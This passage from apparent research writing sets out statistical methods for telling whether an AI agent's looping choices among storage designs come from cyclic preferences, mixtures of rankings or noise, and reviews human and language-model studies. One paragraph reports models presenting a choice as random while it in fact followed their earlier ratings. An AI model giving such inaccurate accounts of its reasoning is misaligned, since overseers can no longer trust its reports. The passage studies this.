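The two findings are compatible. Most random sets of three outcomes are easy to rank, since few choosers would hesitate between a mug and $5,000. Two steps of one ladder are easier still, because they differ in one property. Ranking is harder when a model has to weigh unlike things, such as happiness and an alligator's life, or page speed and surviving a restart. The looped options are also far from a random sample, since the investigator is testing them because the agent couldn't settle on one. The chance of a cycle among them could be much higher than 1%, but no one has published a figure for it.

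An investigator can use the ladder to check the storage agent's answers. They ask the agent to choose between the cache and each of four databases, which add 40, 20, 10 and 5 milliseconds to each page view and are otherwise identical. The agent should choose the database more often as the delay shrinks, or at least no less often. If it chooses the 40-millisecond database in 45 of 60 answers and the 5-millisecond one in only 20, it isn't basing its answers on the facts in the descriptions, and a circle among the original three designs would be poor evidence of a preference.

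## Telling a preference cycle from noise in repeated answers

An agent that answers the three questions about the file, the database and the cache by flipping a coin will give circular answers one time in four. Repeating the questions doesn't fix this if the investigator records only which design won each pair, because an agent that is evenly split on every pair will show a majority cycle in a quarter of tests, whether it answers each question once or 1,001 times. The investigator also has to look at the size of each majority.

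An agent with a consistent ranking of three options will sometimes give circular answers by mistake. Suppose it follows its ranking on each pair independently with probability p. Its answers form a circle if it errs only when comparing its first choice with its last, or if it gets that pair right and errs on the other two. These outcomes have probabilities p²(1 − p) and p(1 − p)², which add up to p(1 − p). An agent that follows its ranking 80% of the time therefore gives circular answers in 16% of tests.

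*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long written answers, reports preference cycles in 4.7% of tests with GPT-4o as the judge, 12.2% with Llama-4 and 15.3% with Gemini-2.5. The tests exclude any set of three answers in which one wins both of the first two comparisons, so choosing at random would produce cycles in a third of tests. The models' rates are much lower, but they don't show whether the remaining cycles came from random errors or from cyclic preferences.

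### Three conditions on repeated answers

Let P(XY) be the probability that the agent chooses X when it has to pick X or Y. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that, for any three options:

$$P(XY)\ge \tfrac12 \ \text{ and } \ P(YZ)\ge \tfrac12 \ \Rightarrow\ P(XZ)\ge \tfrac12$$

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that an agent that picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also picks A over C at least half the time. An agent with a majority cycle violates this condition. An agent that has one ranking and follows it more than half the time on every pair always meets it, so a clear violation rules out a single ranking with occasional slips.

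Strong stochastic transitivity asks for more:

$$P(XY)\ge \tfrac12 \ \text{ and } \ P(YZ)\ge \tfrac12 \ \Rightarrow\ P(XZ)\ge \max\{P(XY),\,P(YZ)\}$$

Suppose the storage agent chooses the database over the cache 80% of the time, the cache over the file 80% of the time, and the database over the file only 60% of the time. These preferences meet the weak condition because they form no cycle, but they break the strong one, which requires the last figure to be at least 80%. This rules out models in which each option has one score and the agent compares scores after adding independent noise of the same size to each, because in those models a larger gap between scores always means a more lopsided choice. The agent could still have a single ranking. The formula that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allows some outcomes to be noisier than others, so it can break the strong condition while always meeting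 the weak one.

The triangle condition concerns mixtures of orderings:

$$P(XY)+P(YZ)+P(ZX)\le 2$$

No consistent ranking can put X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, so each ranking agrees with at most two of these three preferences. If the agent draws a ranking each time and follows it without error, the probabilities of the three choices can't add up to more than 2. For the storage agent, this "loop sum" is P(database over file) + P(cache over database) + P(file over cache). A loop sum clearly above 2 rules out every error-free mixture of consistent rankings.

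### How consistent rankings can add up to a circle

In the 18th century, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority of voters can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even when every voter has a consistent ranking. The same thing can happen within one agent that draws a different ranking on different occasions. Suppose the storage agent always weighs the same three criteria but changes their order of importance:

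| Criteria, most important first | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| Safe writes, speed, surviving a restart | Cache, database, file |
| Speed, surviving a restart, safe writes | File, cache, database |
| Surviving a restart, safe writes, speed | Database, file, cache |

If the agent uses each order a third of the time, it chooses the database over the file, the cache over the database, and the file over the cache, each two-thirds of the time. Its pooled answers form a circle with a loop sum of exactly 2, although it never has a circular preference.

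Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate this with a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each 20 times out of 30. She does this because she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place.

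Another adviser in their story chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. These choices look more orderly and meet the weak condition. But the rates for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which is more than 2, so no mixture of rankings could produce these choices without error.

But a single ranking with errors could produce a sum above 2. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) gives the same three figures for a person who always ranks A over B over C but errs on 10% of choices between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 30% between A and C. So a sum slightly above 2 isn't enough to establish a cyclic preference. If the agent errs on at most a fraction e of its answers to any pair, the limit for any mixture of rankings rises to 2 + e, which stays below 2.5 if e is below one half.

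### Three sets of counts

Suppose three investigators ask the storage agent to compare the designs in pairs and get these results:

| Database over file, cache over database, file over cache | Largest one-sided p | Loop sum | Standard error of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 13 and 12 out of 20 | 0.25 | 1.95 | 0.18 |
| 70, 65 and 60 out of 100 | 0.03 | 1.95 | 0.08 |
| 90, 88 and 85 out of 100 | Below 0.001 | 2.63 | 0.06 |

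The one-sided p-value is the probability that fair coin flips would pick the expected design at least as often as the agent did. A majority cycle requires a real majority on all three pairs, so the investigator should report the largest of the three p-values. The standard error is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p)/n over the three pairs, where p is the observed share for each pair.

The first set of counts is inconclusive. A fair coin would land heads 12 or more times in 20 flips about a quarter of the time, so the agent could be evenly split between the file and the cache. The second set has the same percentages but five times as many answers, which makes all three majorities hard to attribute to chance. The agent probably has a majority cycle, which would rule out a single ranking with occasional slips. But a loop sum of 1.95 is consistent with a mixture of rankings, and more answers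 at the same rates would not rule out such a mixture.

In the third set, the loop sum is about 11 standard errors above 2, so no error-free mixture fits. It's also more than two standard errors above 2.5, which makes a mixture with errors unlikely too. We would expect this pattern from a strong cyclic preference.

These p values assume that the investigator took the direction of the cycle from the agent's run before asking the questions. If a cycle in either direction would have counted, the p value should be doubled. Having more options also makes it easier to find a cycle by accident. Five designs, for example, have 10 sets of three and 20 possible cycles of three. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore recommend testing all the conditions together.

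A weak cyclic preference may be impossible to confirm. If the agent chooses in the direction of the loop 75% of the time on each of the three pairs, about 60 answers per pair give an 80% chance of showing that the three probabilities sum to more than 2. At 70%, the same chance requires about 400 answers per pair. At 65%, the true sum is 1.95, so collecting more answers can't confirm the preference.

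The lack of a circle in the counts also doesn't establish a consistent ranking, as Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out. Most tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it, so too few answers will always seem to support it. Toyoda's test assumes the opposite and asks whether the answers rule out a failure of the weak condition. For three options, let x be the observed share for each pair in the direction of the loop, and let each pair's score be:

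$$D(x)=2n\,[\,x\ln 2x+(1-x)\ln 2(1-x)\,]$$

The investigator adds up the scores of the pairs whose share is below one half, does the same for those above one half, and keeps the smaller total. If it is above 4.23, it supports weak transitivity at the 5% level. For example, if the shares are 75%, 40% and 30% with 100 answers each, the totals are 20.5 and 26.2, so the agent very probably has no majority cycle. If the shares are instead 54%, 56% and 42%, the smaller total is only 2.1. The majorities in those answers don't form a cycle, but the shares are too close to 50% to show that the agent has a ranking.

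### Answers that add no information

All these calculations assume that each answer is a separate random draw. Greedy decoding (temperature zero) violates this assumption because it always picks the most likely token. Suppose the agent answers with a single letter and chooses each of the three designs in the loop over the one before it with probability 0.52. At temperature 1, its loop sum would be close to 1.56. At temperature zero, 100 repetitions of each comparison would produce counts of 100, 100 and 100 and a loop sum of 3, so three near-ties would look like the strongest possible cyclic preference.

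Repeating a question at temperature zero checks whether the software gives repeatable results. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' taste in films, asks each model the same question 10 times at temperature zero and requires the answers to agree at least 95% of the time on average. To judge the preference cycles in its main data, the study compares their number with the number expected from coin flips and the number expected from noisy answers based on one score per film.

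Rewording a question doesn't make all the answers independent either, because answers to the same wording share its bias. The earlier plan had 12 prompts per pair, with five sessions each. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the standard correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, so the 60 answers count as about 20 independent ones. A result of 42 out of 60 has a one-sided p of about 0.001 if all the answers are independent, but after the correction it is equivalent to 14 out of 20, with a p of 0.06. Adding wordings would increase the effective sample size much more than adding sessions with the same prompts, which would barely change it.

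If the agent answers with one token and the software shows token probabilities, the investigator can read P(XY) for a given prompt directly, without sampling. This doesn't work for an agent that reasons before answering, because its choice depends on which line of reasoning it happens to write.

### The dispute over Tversky's gamblers

Most of these methods come from a debate about human preferences. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce reliable preference cycles using five gambles, which ranged from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Neighbouring gambles differed by 25 cents in the prize and 1/24 in the chance of winning, which was shown to participants as a slice of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better odds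 when the gambles were further apart.

Tversky ran a preliminary session with eighteen Harvard undergraduates and invited back the eight who seemed to choose this way. Each then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. One student chose the riskier of two neighbouring gambles between 75% and 85% of the time, but chose the riskiest gamble over the safest only 15% of the time. Six of the eight had at least one majority cycle, and Tversky's statistical test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of them.

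Regenwetter and colleagues argue that Tversky's evidence is weak. A 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne found that only one of the violations was significant under the correct statistical distribution. Even a real majority cycle could come from a person whose ranking changes between choices, so Regenwetter and colleagues tested the triangle condition instead. With up to five options, if choices meet this condition for every set of three, some mixture of rankings can produce them. Six of Tversky's eight students violated the condition, but only one did so significantly.

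The student with the 15% figure shows why. For three of the gambles, the sum was 0.45 + 0.85 + 0.85 = 2.15. With 20 choices per pair, that is less than one standard error above 2. Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 people and three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 resulting data sets broke the condition significantly, both from the same person.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, replied that the triangle condition can miss circular preferences. Suppose a person's answers form a circle in every session, going one way in 66 sessions and the other way in 34. Each pair then has a 66% majority and the sum is 1.98, almost the same as in Condorcet's case. The totals for each pair can't distinguish this person from one who is always consistent. Birnbaum therefore looks at the whole set of answers a person gives in a session.

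His "true-and-error" model assumes that a person keeps the same preferences within a short session but sometimes makes mistakes. Each session includes every question twice. If the person makes an error with probability e, the two answers to a question should differ with this probability:

$$P(\text{answers differ}) = 2e(1-e)$$

If the two answers to a repeated question differ 18% of the time, the error rate e is 0.1. Once the error rates are known, the model can estimate how often each of the eight possible sets of preferences occurs, including the two cycles. In the 2021 study, 22 people answered each question twice in each of 30 sessions. Someone who always picked the gamble more likely to beat the other would have shown cyclic preferences. Most participants' answers were consistent with transitivity, but seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least some of the time.

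The dispute over Tversky's experiment is still open. *Risky decision making* notes that recent replication attempts did not reproduce the pattern. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found that many people broke the weak condition in a predictable way. These findings conflict less than they seem, because people can break the weak condition without having a circular preference. Tversky's data can't settle the dispute because only the totals for each pair survive. An investigator testing an agent should therefore record which session each answer came from.

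### Results from language models

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave gambles like Tversky's to ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, writing the prizes and odds in six different ways. They collected 60,000 answers and computed 600 Bayes factors, which compare how well two statistical models predict the same data. Only 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten against a mixture of rankings and one against weak stochastic transitivity.

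All 11 came from versions trained to chat or follow instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred when the prompt gave the odds as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize, so the wording may have contributed. These models are old, and they answered with a single token. Each test also had only 20 answers per pair, so it could easily have missed a weak cycle.

Chawla and colleagues found less consistency in seven newer open-weight models. In four tasks, the models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, which of two cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and every model compared every pair. For each set of three items, the researchers measured how far the choices fell short of the strong condition. In the earlier example with 80%, 80% and 60%, the shortfall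 is 0.2. They then simulated data from the best-fitting statistical model that gives each item one score, and found that the real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. This held when they analysed each prompt wording and order separately.

Some of the failures were preference cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

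Chawla and colleagues compare only models that give each item one score and independent noise of the same kind, so they claim too much when they say this rules out every random utility model. Many writers also count mixtures of rankings as random utility models, and Chawla and colleagues themselves propose such a mixture as the explanation. A single ranking with more noise on some items than others could also fail their test.

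Chawla and colleagues' mixture model allows up to five sets of scores, along with some random choices. In most cases it predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single set. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit settled on one set of scores even though the strong condition had failed there too, so something else must be producing the inconsistency in those cases. They acknowledge that they can't separate a mixture from noise that affects several items together.

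A mixture of rankings can come from an unstable belief rather than from different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in some of its rankings and 41st in its main one. The storage agent's estimate of how much a database slows the pages could vary in the same way, and its answers would then look like a mixture of rankings. Giving the agent a fact sheet might stabilize the estimate.

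Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models, including GPT-5.2, by asking which of two moral violations was worse. They tested each model on 12 sets of seven violations and read the probability of each answer directly. Of the 60 sets of choices, 36 met weak stochastic transitivity. With seven options, coin flips would meet it only about 0.2% of the time, so the models' choices had a good deal of structure. But in 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or the transitivity violations.

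Only 13 of the 60 sets in Wasson and colleagues' test fitted a mixture of rankings, which seems to contradict Chawla and colleagues. This is probably because the test's mixture allows no errors, while the one Chawla and colleagues fitted does. With exact probabilities and seven options, even a small departure from the mixture fails the test. Wasson and colleagues also had the models answer without reasoning, so an agent that reasons before it chooses may behave differently.

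Pooling made the models look more consistent than they were. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. None of Gemini's individual sets fitted a mixture, but its average did. Pooling can also create a cycle, such as when three wordings each lead the storage agent to put a different criterion first. The investigator should therefore calculate the loop sum for each wording and order before combining them. Calculating them separately takes far more than five answers per prompt, so it may be better to use fewer wordings and ask each one 100 times.

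### Testing whether one ranking lasts through a run

A mixture of rankings can make an agent loop if it draws a new ranking at each step. Suppose the storage agent draws one of the three rankings in the table at every review, but compares its current design only with the next one in the loop. It will switch at two reviews out of three on average, so in 20 reviews it will make about 13 switches and complete four laps, always in the same direction, even though each switch follows from a consistent ranking. If it considered all three designs and moved to its favourite, it would move in both directions, because each ranking has a different favourite.

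An agent that kept one ranking for the whole run would stop after at most two switches, so a mixture of rankings can explain a loop only if the agent changes rankings during the run. A ranking lasts only if something in the context preserves it, such as an earlier statement that surviving a restart matters most.

To test this, the investigator can save 60 runs at the same stage and make three copies of each. Each copy gets a different one of the three pairwise questions, so the agent can't adjust one answer to fit another. The three answers from copies of the same run form a set. The table shows how three different agents would answer if each chose in the direction of the loop two-thirds of the time on every pair.

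| Agent | Loop sum | Runs in which all three answers follow the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Draws one of three rankings and keeps it for the run | 2 | 0% |
| Draws a new ranking for each answer | 2 | 30% |
| Follows the circle in two-thirds of runs and the reverse circle in the rest | 2 | 67% |

The loop sum doesn't distinguish these agents, but in 60 runs the counts in the last column would be about 0, 18 and 40. The 18 is about 30% of the runs, which is (2/3)³, the chance that three separate draws all follow the loop. An agent with a weak cyclic preference that makes independent errors a third of the time would also score 30%, so in that case these answers can't distinguish a cyclic preference from a changing ranking.

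Real answers include errors, so it helps to make six copies of each run and ask every question twice. Suppose the agent keeps one ranking per run but gets 10% of its answers wrong. Two answers to the same question will differ 18% of the time if they come from copies of the same run, and about 46% if they come from different runs. If the agent draws a new ranking for each answer, the two rates will be the same.

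The investigator can also repeat the questions at several points in a run. When Birnbaum reanalysed the choices of Regenwetter and colleagues' 18 participants, he found that 15 of them answered less consistently as the gap between repetitions grew. An agent's ranking might drift in the same way, lasting for ten steps but not for forty. Copies made at one point would then seem to have a stable ranking, even though the drift could produce a loop over a long run.

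## Checking that the stated preferences predict the next move

An agent can give circular answers about the file, the database and the cache but loop for another reason, such as a broken test. It can also loop when its ranking is consistent. To test whether the stated preferences explain the loop, the investigator has to use them to predict the agent's next move in situations where the other causes would produce a different one.

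The questions can even create a cycle that the run doesn't contain. *Intransitive Choices* (1996) proves that if a chooser's beliefs about the quality of the options depend on which options are on offer, cyclic choices will appear, however small the shift in beliefs. An agent asked to pick between the database and the cache might infer that the service needs speed, since speed is the obvious difference between them. In the run, nobody asks the agent to choose between the two, so it has no reason to draw that inference.

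### One challenger at a time or the whole menu

An agent with a cyclic preference will loop if it compares its current design with one alternative at a time. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book on rational choice, calls this myopic choice, meaning that the agent treats each decision as if it were its only one.

If the agent weighs all three designs together, its pairwise preferences no longer determine its choice, because each design loses to another. The book considers a rule for such cases that rejects an option only if another option beats it and also beats everything the rejected option beats. The rule permits all three designs, so an agent following it could pick the cache every time and never loop.

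Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, similarly argues that preferences between pairs of options often fail to carry over to a larger menu. The paper uses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would then seem cowardly. Offered all three, he can happily choose Rome, since that looks cultured and not cowardly.

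An agent that can see it has already given up the file may also refuse to go back to it. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* points out that the usual argument assumes past choices don't affect the present one.

### Finding the alternatives in the trace

For each reversal, the investigator lists the designs the agent compares in the text between the end of one migration and the first action of the next. Explanations written after the move don't count, because the agent may have added them to justify it.

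A comparison between the two designs that are not in place would show that the agent is choosing among all three. For example, it might remark that the cache is faster than the file but loses the settings on a restart. Naming all three designs is not enough, because an agent with its settings in the database could compare each alternative only with the database. It would then choose the cache, and the loop would continue.

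If the agent compared only the current design with its successor in 10 of 12 reversals, the pairwise answers are relevant to most of the loop. If it compared all three designs in most reversals, the investigator should ask it to choose from all three at once, in varied orders, and use those answers for the predictions.

The absence of a comparison from the written reasoning is weaker evidence, because that reasoning may be incomplete. Developers often provide only a summary of it, and even the full reasoning can misdescribe the choice. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities. Several models tended to pick the one they had rated higher in a separate session, but they mostly presented the pick as random.

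The investigator can check the reading by restarting the agent before a reversal and adding one neutral line that lists the three designs. Suppose the agent moves from the file to the database in 17 of 20 runs without the line and 8 of 20 with it, while an unrelated line of the same length changes nothing. In that case, the agent probably wasn't considering the cache until the line mentioned it.

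### Predicting the next reversal

The useful predictions are about moves that the loop has never included. Every hypothesis that fits the loop so far predicts that the agent will repeat its last lap, so getting that prediction right is almost no evidence for a preference.

An agent that always switches from the file to the database, then to the cache, then back to the file has never been offered a switch in the other direction. The investigator can set up all six switches in fresh copies of the service, with the new design ready on a separate code branch. The agent either merges the branch or leaves it, then continues the task with the design it chose. Before any of these runs, the investigator writes down the move that the neutral pairwise answers predict for each one.

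If each invented agent from the pairwise comparisons acts as it answered the questions about replacing a design, ten runs of each switch would give 51 correct predictions out of 60 (85%) for the cyclic agent, which accepts only the switches that follow the loop. The state-dependent agent accepts nearly every switch, so only 33 of 60 predictions (55%) would be correct. The 95% Wilson intervals for the two agents don't overlap.

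If the agent's answers form a consistent ranking with the database first, but the agent still moves to the cache, something other than that ranking is producing the move.

Making the agent carry out its choice matters. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start work on the one they chose. More capable models were less likely to show preference cycles among questions the models could answer (correlation −0.67). But models that strongly favoured the first or second position produced more cycles. On a set of occupational tasks, the link between capability and fewer cycles was weak and not significant once Wang and colleagues excluded those models.

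They prefer the results with all the models included, because circular choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable for measuring coherence but not for diagnosing a loop, because an agent that favours whichever design comes first needs a different repair from one whose criteria conflict.

### Adding a cost to switching

The investigator can also tell the agent that each migration takes the service offline for a set time, and increase that time until the loop stops. Tagliabue and Dung (2025) used a similar method in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*. They let Claude models explore four virtual rooms containing different kinds of messages, then added costs and rewards to see whether the models changed where they went. Stated preferences and behaviour generally agreed, though more closely in some models and conditions than in others.

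*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered models money for putting up with inconvenience and defined the price as the sum a model accepts half the time. Similarly, the limit for each switch can be defined as the downtime at which the agent makes that switch in half of runs. Some models, however, suddenly rejected offers of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000, so it's better to avoid round numbers and test many values. Most also undervalued better options that involved no inconvenience. For the comparison without downtime, the investigator should therefore leave downtime out of the prompt instead of setting it to zero.

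In the table, every 12 minutes of downtime halves the odds that an invented agent will make a switch. Each agent is equally likely to make any of the three switches in the loop, and the figures in brackets are its chances of completing a lap.

| Downtime per switch | Near-tie | Weak cyclic preference | Strong cyclic preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 50% (13%) | 60% (22%) | 90% (73%) |
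| 12 minutes | 33% (4%) | 43% (8%) | 82% (55%) |
| 24 minutes | 20% (1%) | 27% (2%) | 69% (33%) |
| 36 minutes | 11% (0.1%) | 16% (0.4%) | 53% (15%) |

Laps nearly disappear at 12 minutes of downtime for both the near-tie and the weak cyclic preference. It would take about 400 runs of each agent to reliably tell 33% from 43%. An agent can also refuse a small amount of downtime and still have a preference. According to *Money-Pump Arguments*, anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another should be willing to give up something for it, but the amount may be tiny. An agent that prefers the cache to the database could accept two minutes of downtime to get it but refuse 12.

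The point where the loop stops is more informative. In a real agent, the three preferences will probably differ in strength. Suppose the agent would accept 40 minutes of downtime to move from the file to the database, 15 to move from the database to the cache, and 30 to move from the cache to the file. As the downtime per move rises past 15 minutes, the agent should start settling on the database. The investigator can predict where it will stop from the pair with the weakest preference, though a small majority in the answers doesn't always indicate a weak preference.

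Foresight can produce the same result. Suppose an agent with cyclic preferences starts with the file and knows that exactly three offers are coming: the database, then the cache, then the file again for a small fee. It would accept the last offer, so taking the cache means ending up with the file and paying for it. It prefers the database to that, so it moves once and stops. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes other sequences that catch even agents who plan ahead, but a stated cost could easily prompt the storage agent to notice that it is going in circles. If it mentions this in its reasoning, the point where it stopped doesn't measure how much it prefers one design to another.

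A sampling fault might not respond to the size of the cost. If any new sentence about the service breaks the loop, even an irrelevant one, the interruption probably stopped it.

### Removing one option

If the agent has a cyclic preference, removing any one design should leave it with a clear favourite. It should choose the database when the cache is removed, the cache when the file is removed, and the file when the database is removed. No consistent ranking predicts all three results, because the top-ranked design would win both tests that include it. This check also works for an agent that considers the whole menu, since each test leaves only two designs.

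Each time the investigator makes a design unavailable, they should give the agent the same reason, such as that the hosting company doesn't support it, and check that the agent doesn't build a close substitute. They should test each remaining pair from both starting designs. When the cache is unavailable, an agent that says it prefers the database to the file should switch once if it starts with the file and stay put if it starts with the database.

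Real agents won't settle perfectly. If the cyclic agent chooses the database over the file 85% of the time, it will still switch about five times in 20 reviews, but it will spend most of them with the database. An agent with a near-tie between the two would switch about ten times and spend about half the reviews with each. The state-dependent agent, which replaces the file 90% of the time and the database 75% of the time, would switch about 16 times.

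The five hypotheses make different predictions for the three checks.

| Hypothesis | Predicting the six switches from pairwise answers | Raising the cost of switching | Removing one design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling pathology | Works in fresh sessions, but fails on at least one move per lap in the looping context | Little relation to the size of the cost | Agent settles on the higher-ranked design once the context is cleared |
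| Near-tie | Right about half the time | Laps stop at a small cost | Agent wavers between the two that remain |
| Mixture of orderings | Right about as often as the pooled majorities suggest | Laps fade gradually if some rankings involve strong preferences | Agent favours the majority choice but goes back whenever it draws another ranking |
| State-dependent preference | Fails for neutral answers, works for answers that mention the current design | Laps stop when the cost outweighs dislike of the current design | Agent alternates between the two that remain |
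| Cyclic preference | Works in both directions | Agent first comes to rest before the weakest switch | Agent settles on a different design for each removal |

### Stated priorities and actual decisions

An agent may not act on its answers. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with their actions in four medical tasks: diagnosing structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and the cause of an infant's crying. For each case, a model estimated the probability of the condition and, separately, diagnosed it, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

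From these answers, Yamin and colleagues inferred how heavily each model seemed to weigh false alarms, missed illnesses and deferrals. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed illness and 0.5 for a deferral, and the model puts the probability of illness at 30%. The expected penalty is 0.7 (0.7 × 1) for diagnosing the illness, 1.5 (0.3 × 5) for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. They then asked the models to state their penalties and counted how often the decisions matched what the inferred penalties predicted, and how often they matched what the stated ones predicted.

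| Model | Costs the model stated for the task | Costs it stated for the specific case | Costs inferred from its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

The last column has an advantage, because Yamin and colleagues inferred those costs from the same decisions used to test them. In some tasks, the models also deferred almost every time, which makes a high match easy to achieve. Yamin and colleagues add that the method describes only observable behaviour, not the mechanism behind it. The method also depends on the models' reported probabilities, though adding noise to those probabilities barely changed the inferred costs.

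The low match for stated costs is still a reason not to ask the storage agent how much it values speed relative to surviving a restart. Asking it to choose between complete designs is closer to what it does in the run. The questions should also give it the same facts it has in the run. When Yamin and colleagues put an explicit probability of illness in the prompt, the models deferred less, and the costs implied by their decisions changed. Telling the agent that the server has a 2% chance of restarting each day could similarly change the preference the investigator is trying to measure.

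Even choices may not carry over from one setting to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models seemed more concerned about others and the environment in dedicated preference questions than in strategic games, where their choices favoured their own payoff. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* suggests that some reported gaps between answers and behaviour arose because researchers asked about broad personality traits, which predict specific actions poorly even in people. This is another reason to ask the agent about this migration in this service rather than about its general attitude to risk.

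### Whether preferences change effort

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

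Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and translated Chinese texts, all as entries in a competition. According to the prompt, if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Three other models judged 8,400 pairs of entries without seeing the outcomes. Excluding ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so there was no clear effect.

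The models could do better work, and the judges could detect it: entries written with an added plea for maximum effort won 76.8% of comparisons. Entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% against entries with no stated cause. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't make preferred outcomes more motivating. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices between pairs aren't evidence of a preference that affects behaviour elsewhere. They didn't test the most capable models because of the cost, and they acknowledge that other preferences or settings might give a different result.

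Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that whether a model's preferences predict what it does depends on the type of behaviour. They measured how five models ranked 72 possible recipients of donations. When a user asked which of two recipients to support, the models' advice closely followed those rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice when they preferred the recipients less.

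Preferences predicted effort less consistently. When correct answers to reading questions would supposedly earn money for a recipient, two models scored higher for recipients they preferred, but by less than one percentage point. One showed signs of the opposite pattern, and two showed no effect. Slama and colleagues also found no effect on longer tasks with tools, but they had too few runs to detect a small one. They kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, and their correlations don't establish that the preferences caused the advice.

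Betley and colleagues, however, found some evidence that a model's preferences affect how long it repeats a failing call. In an exploratory experiment, they asked three models to send money using a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts before each model gave up. Models tried more often for recipients they said they liked, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With fewer than 20 recipients, the lowest correlation could easily be due to chance. If the effect is real, a preference can prolong a run of repeated calls without being cyclic.

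The results on effort are compatible with real preferences. Someone can reliably choose tea over coffee without writing a better essay when the prize is tea. Wang and colleagues define a preference only as a stable disposition to choose, which doesn't require an agent to work harder for what it chooses. Slama and colleagues also suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to do their best whoever benefits, leaving little room for a preference to affect their effort.

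There is evidence that such a disposition helps cause a model's choices. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) identified a pattern in the internal activity of two open-weight models that predicted which of two tasks they would choose. Strengthening or weakening that pattern while a model read the tasks strongly affected which one it completed.

A loop among storage designs is a series of choices, so it is closer to the donation advice than to the writing competition. An agent could write equally good code for all three designs and still keep replacing them because its preferences are cyclic. The evidence for cyclic preferences is how the agent responds to the six switches, the added cost and the missing design, not how hard it works.

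## Asking the agent whether it endorses each reversal

The last of the four tests is to ask the agent to judge what it has already done. If the storage agent, on review, would take back its move from the file to the database, the move was probably a mistake. If it still approves, the move more likely reflects a preference. Economists have tried this on people for decades, with mixed results. A further problem with language models is that some will defend choices they never made.

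### What people do when they see their own inconsistencies

In 1952, the economist Maurice Allais gave the statistician Leonard Savage some hypothetical gambles, and Savage's answers violated the sure-thing principle, which was part of his own theory. Under this principle, if two gambles pay the same amount as each other in some outcomes, the size of that amount shouldn't affect which gamble is better. Savage thought it over, changed his choices and concluded that he had corrected an error.

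In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They gave people similar gambles, showed them an argument for the answer they hadn't given, and let them choose again. Most often, people still broke the principle, which suggests that many of them meant to. The evidence is thin, though. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the study had only 29 subjects and used no real money.

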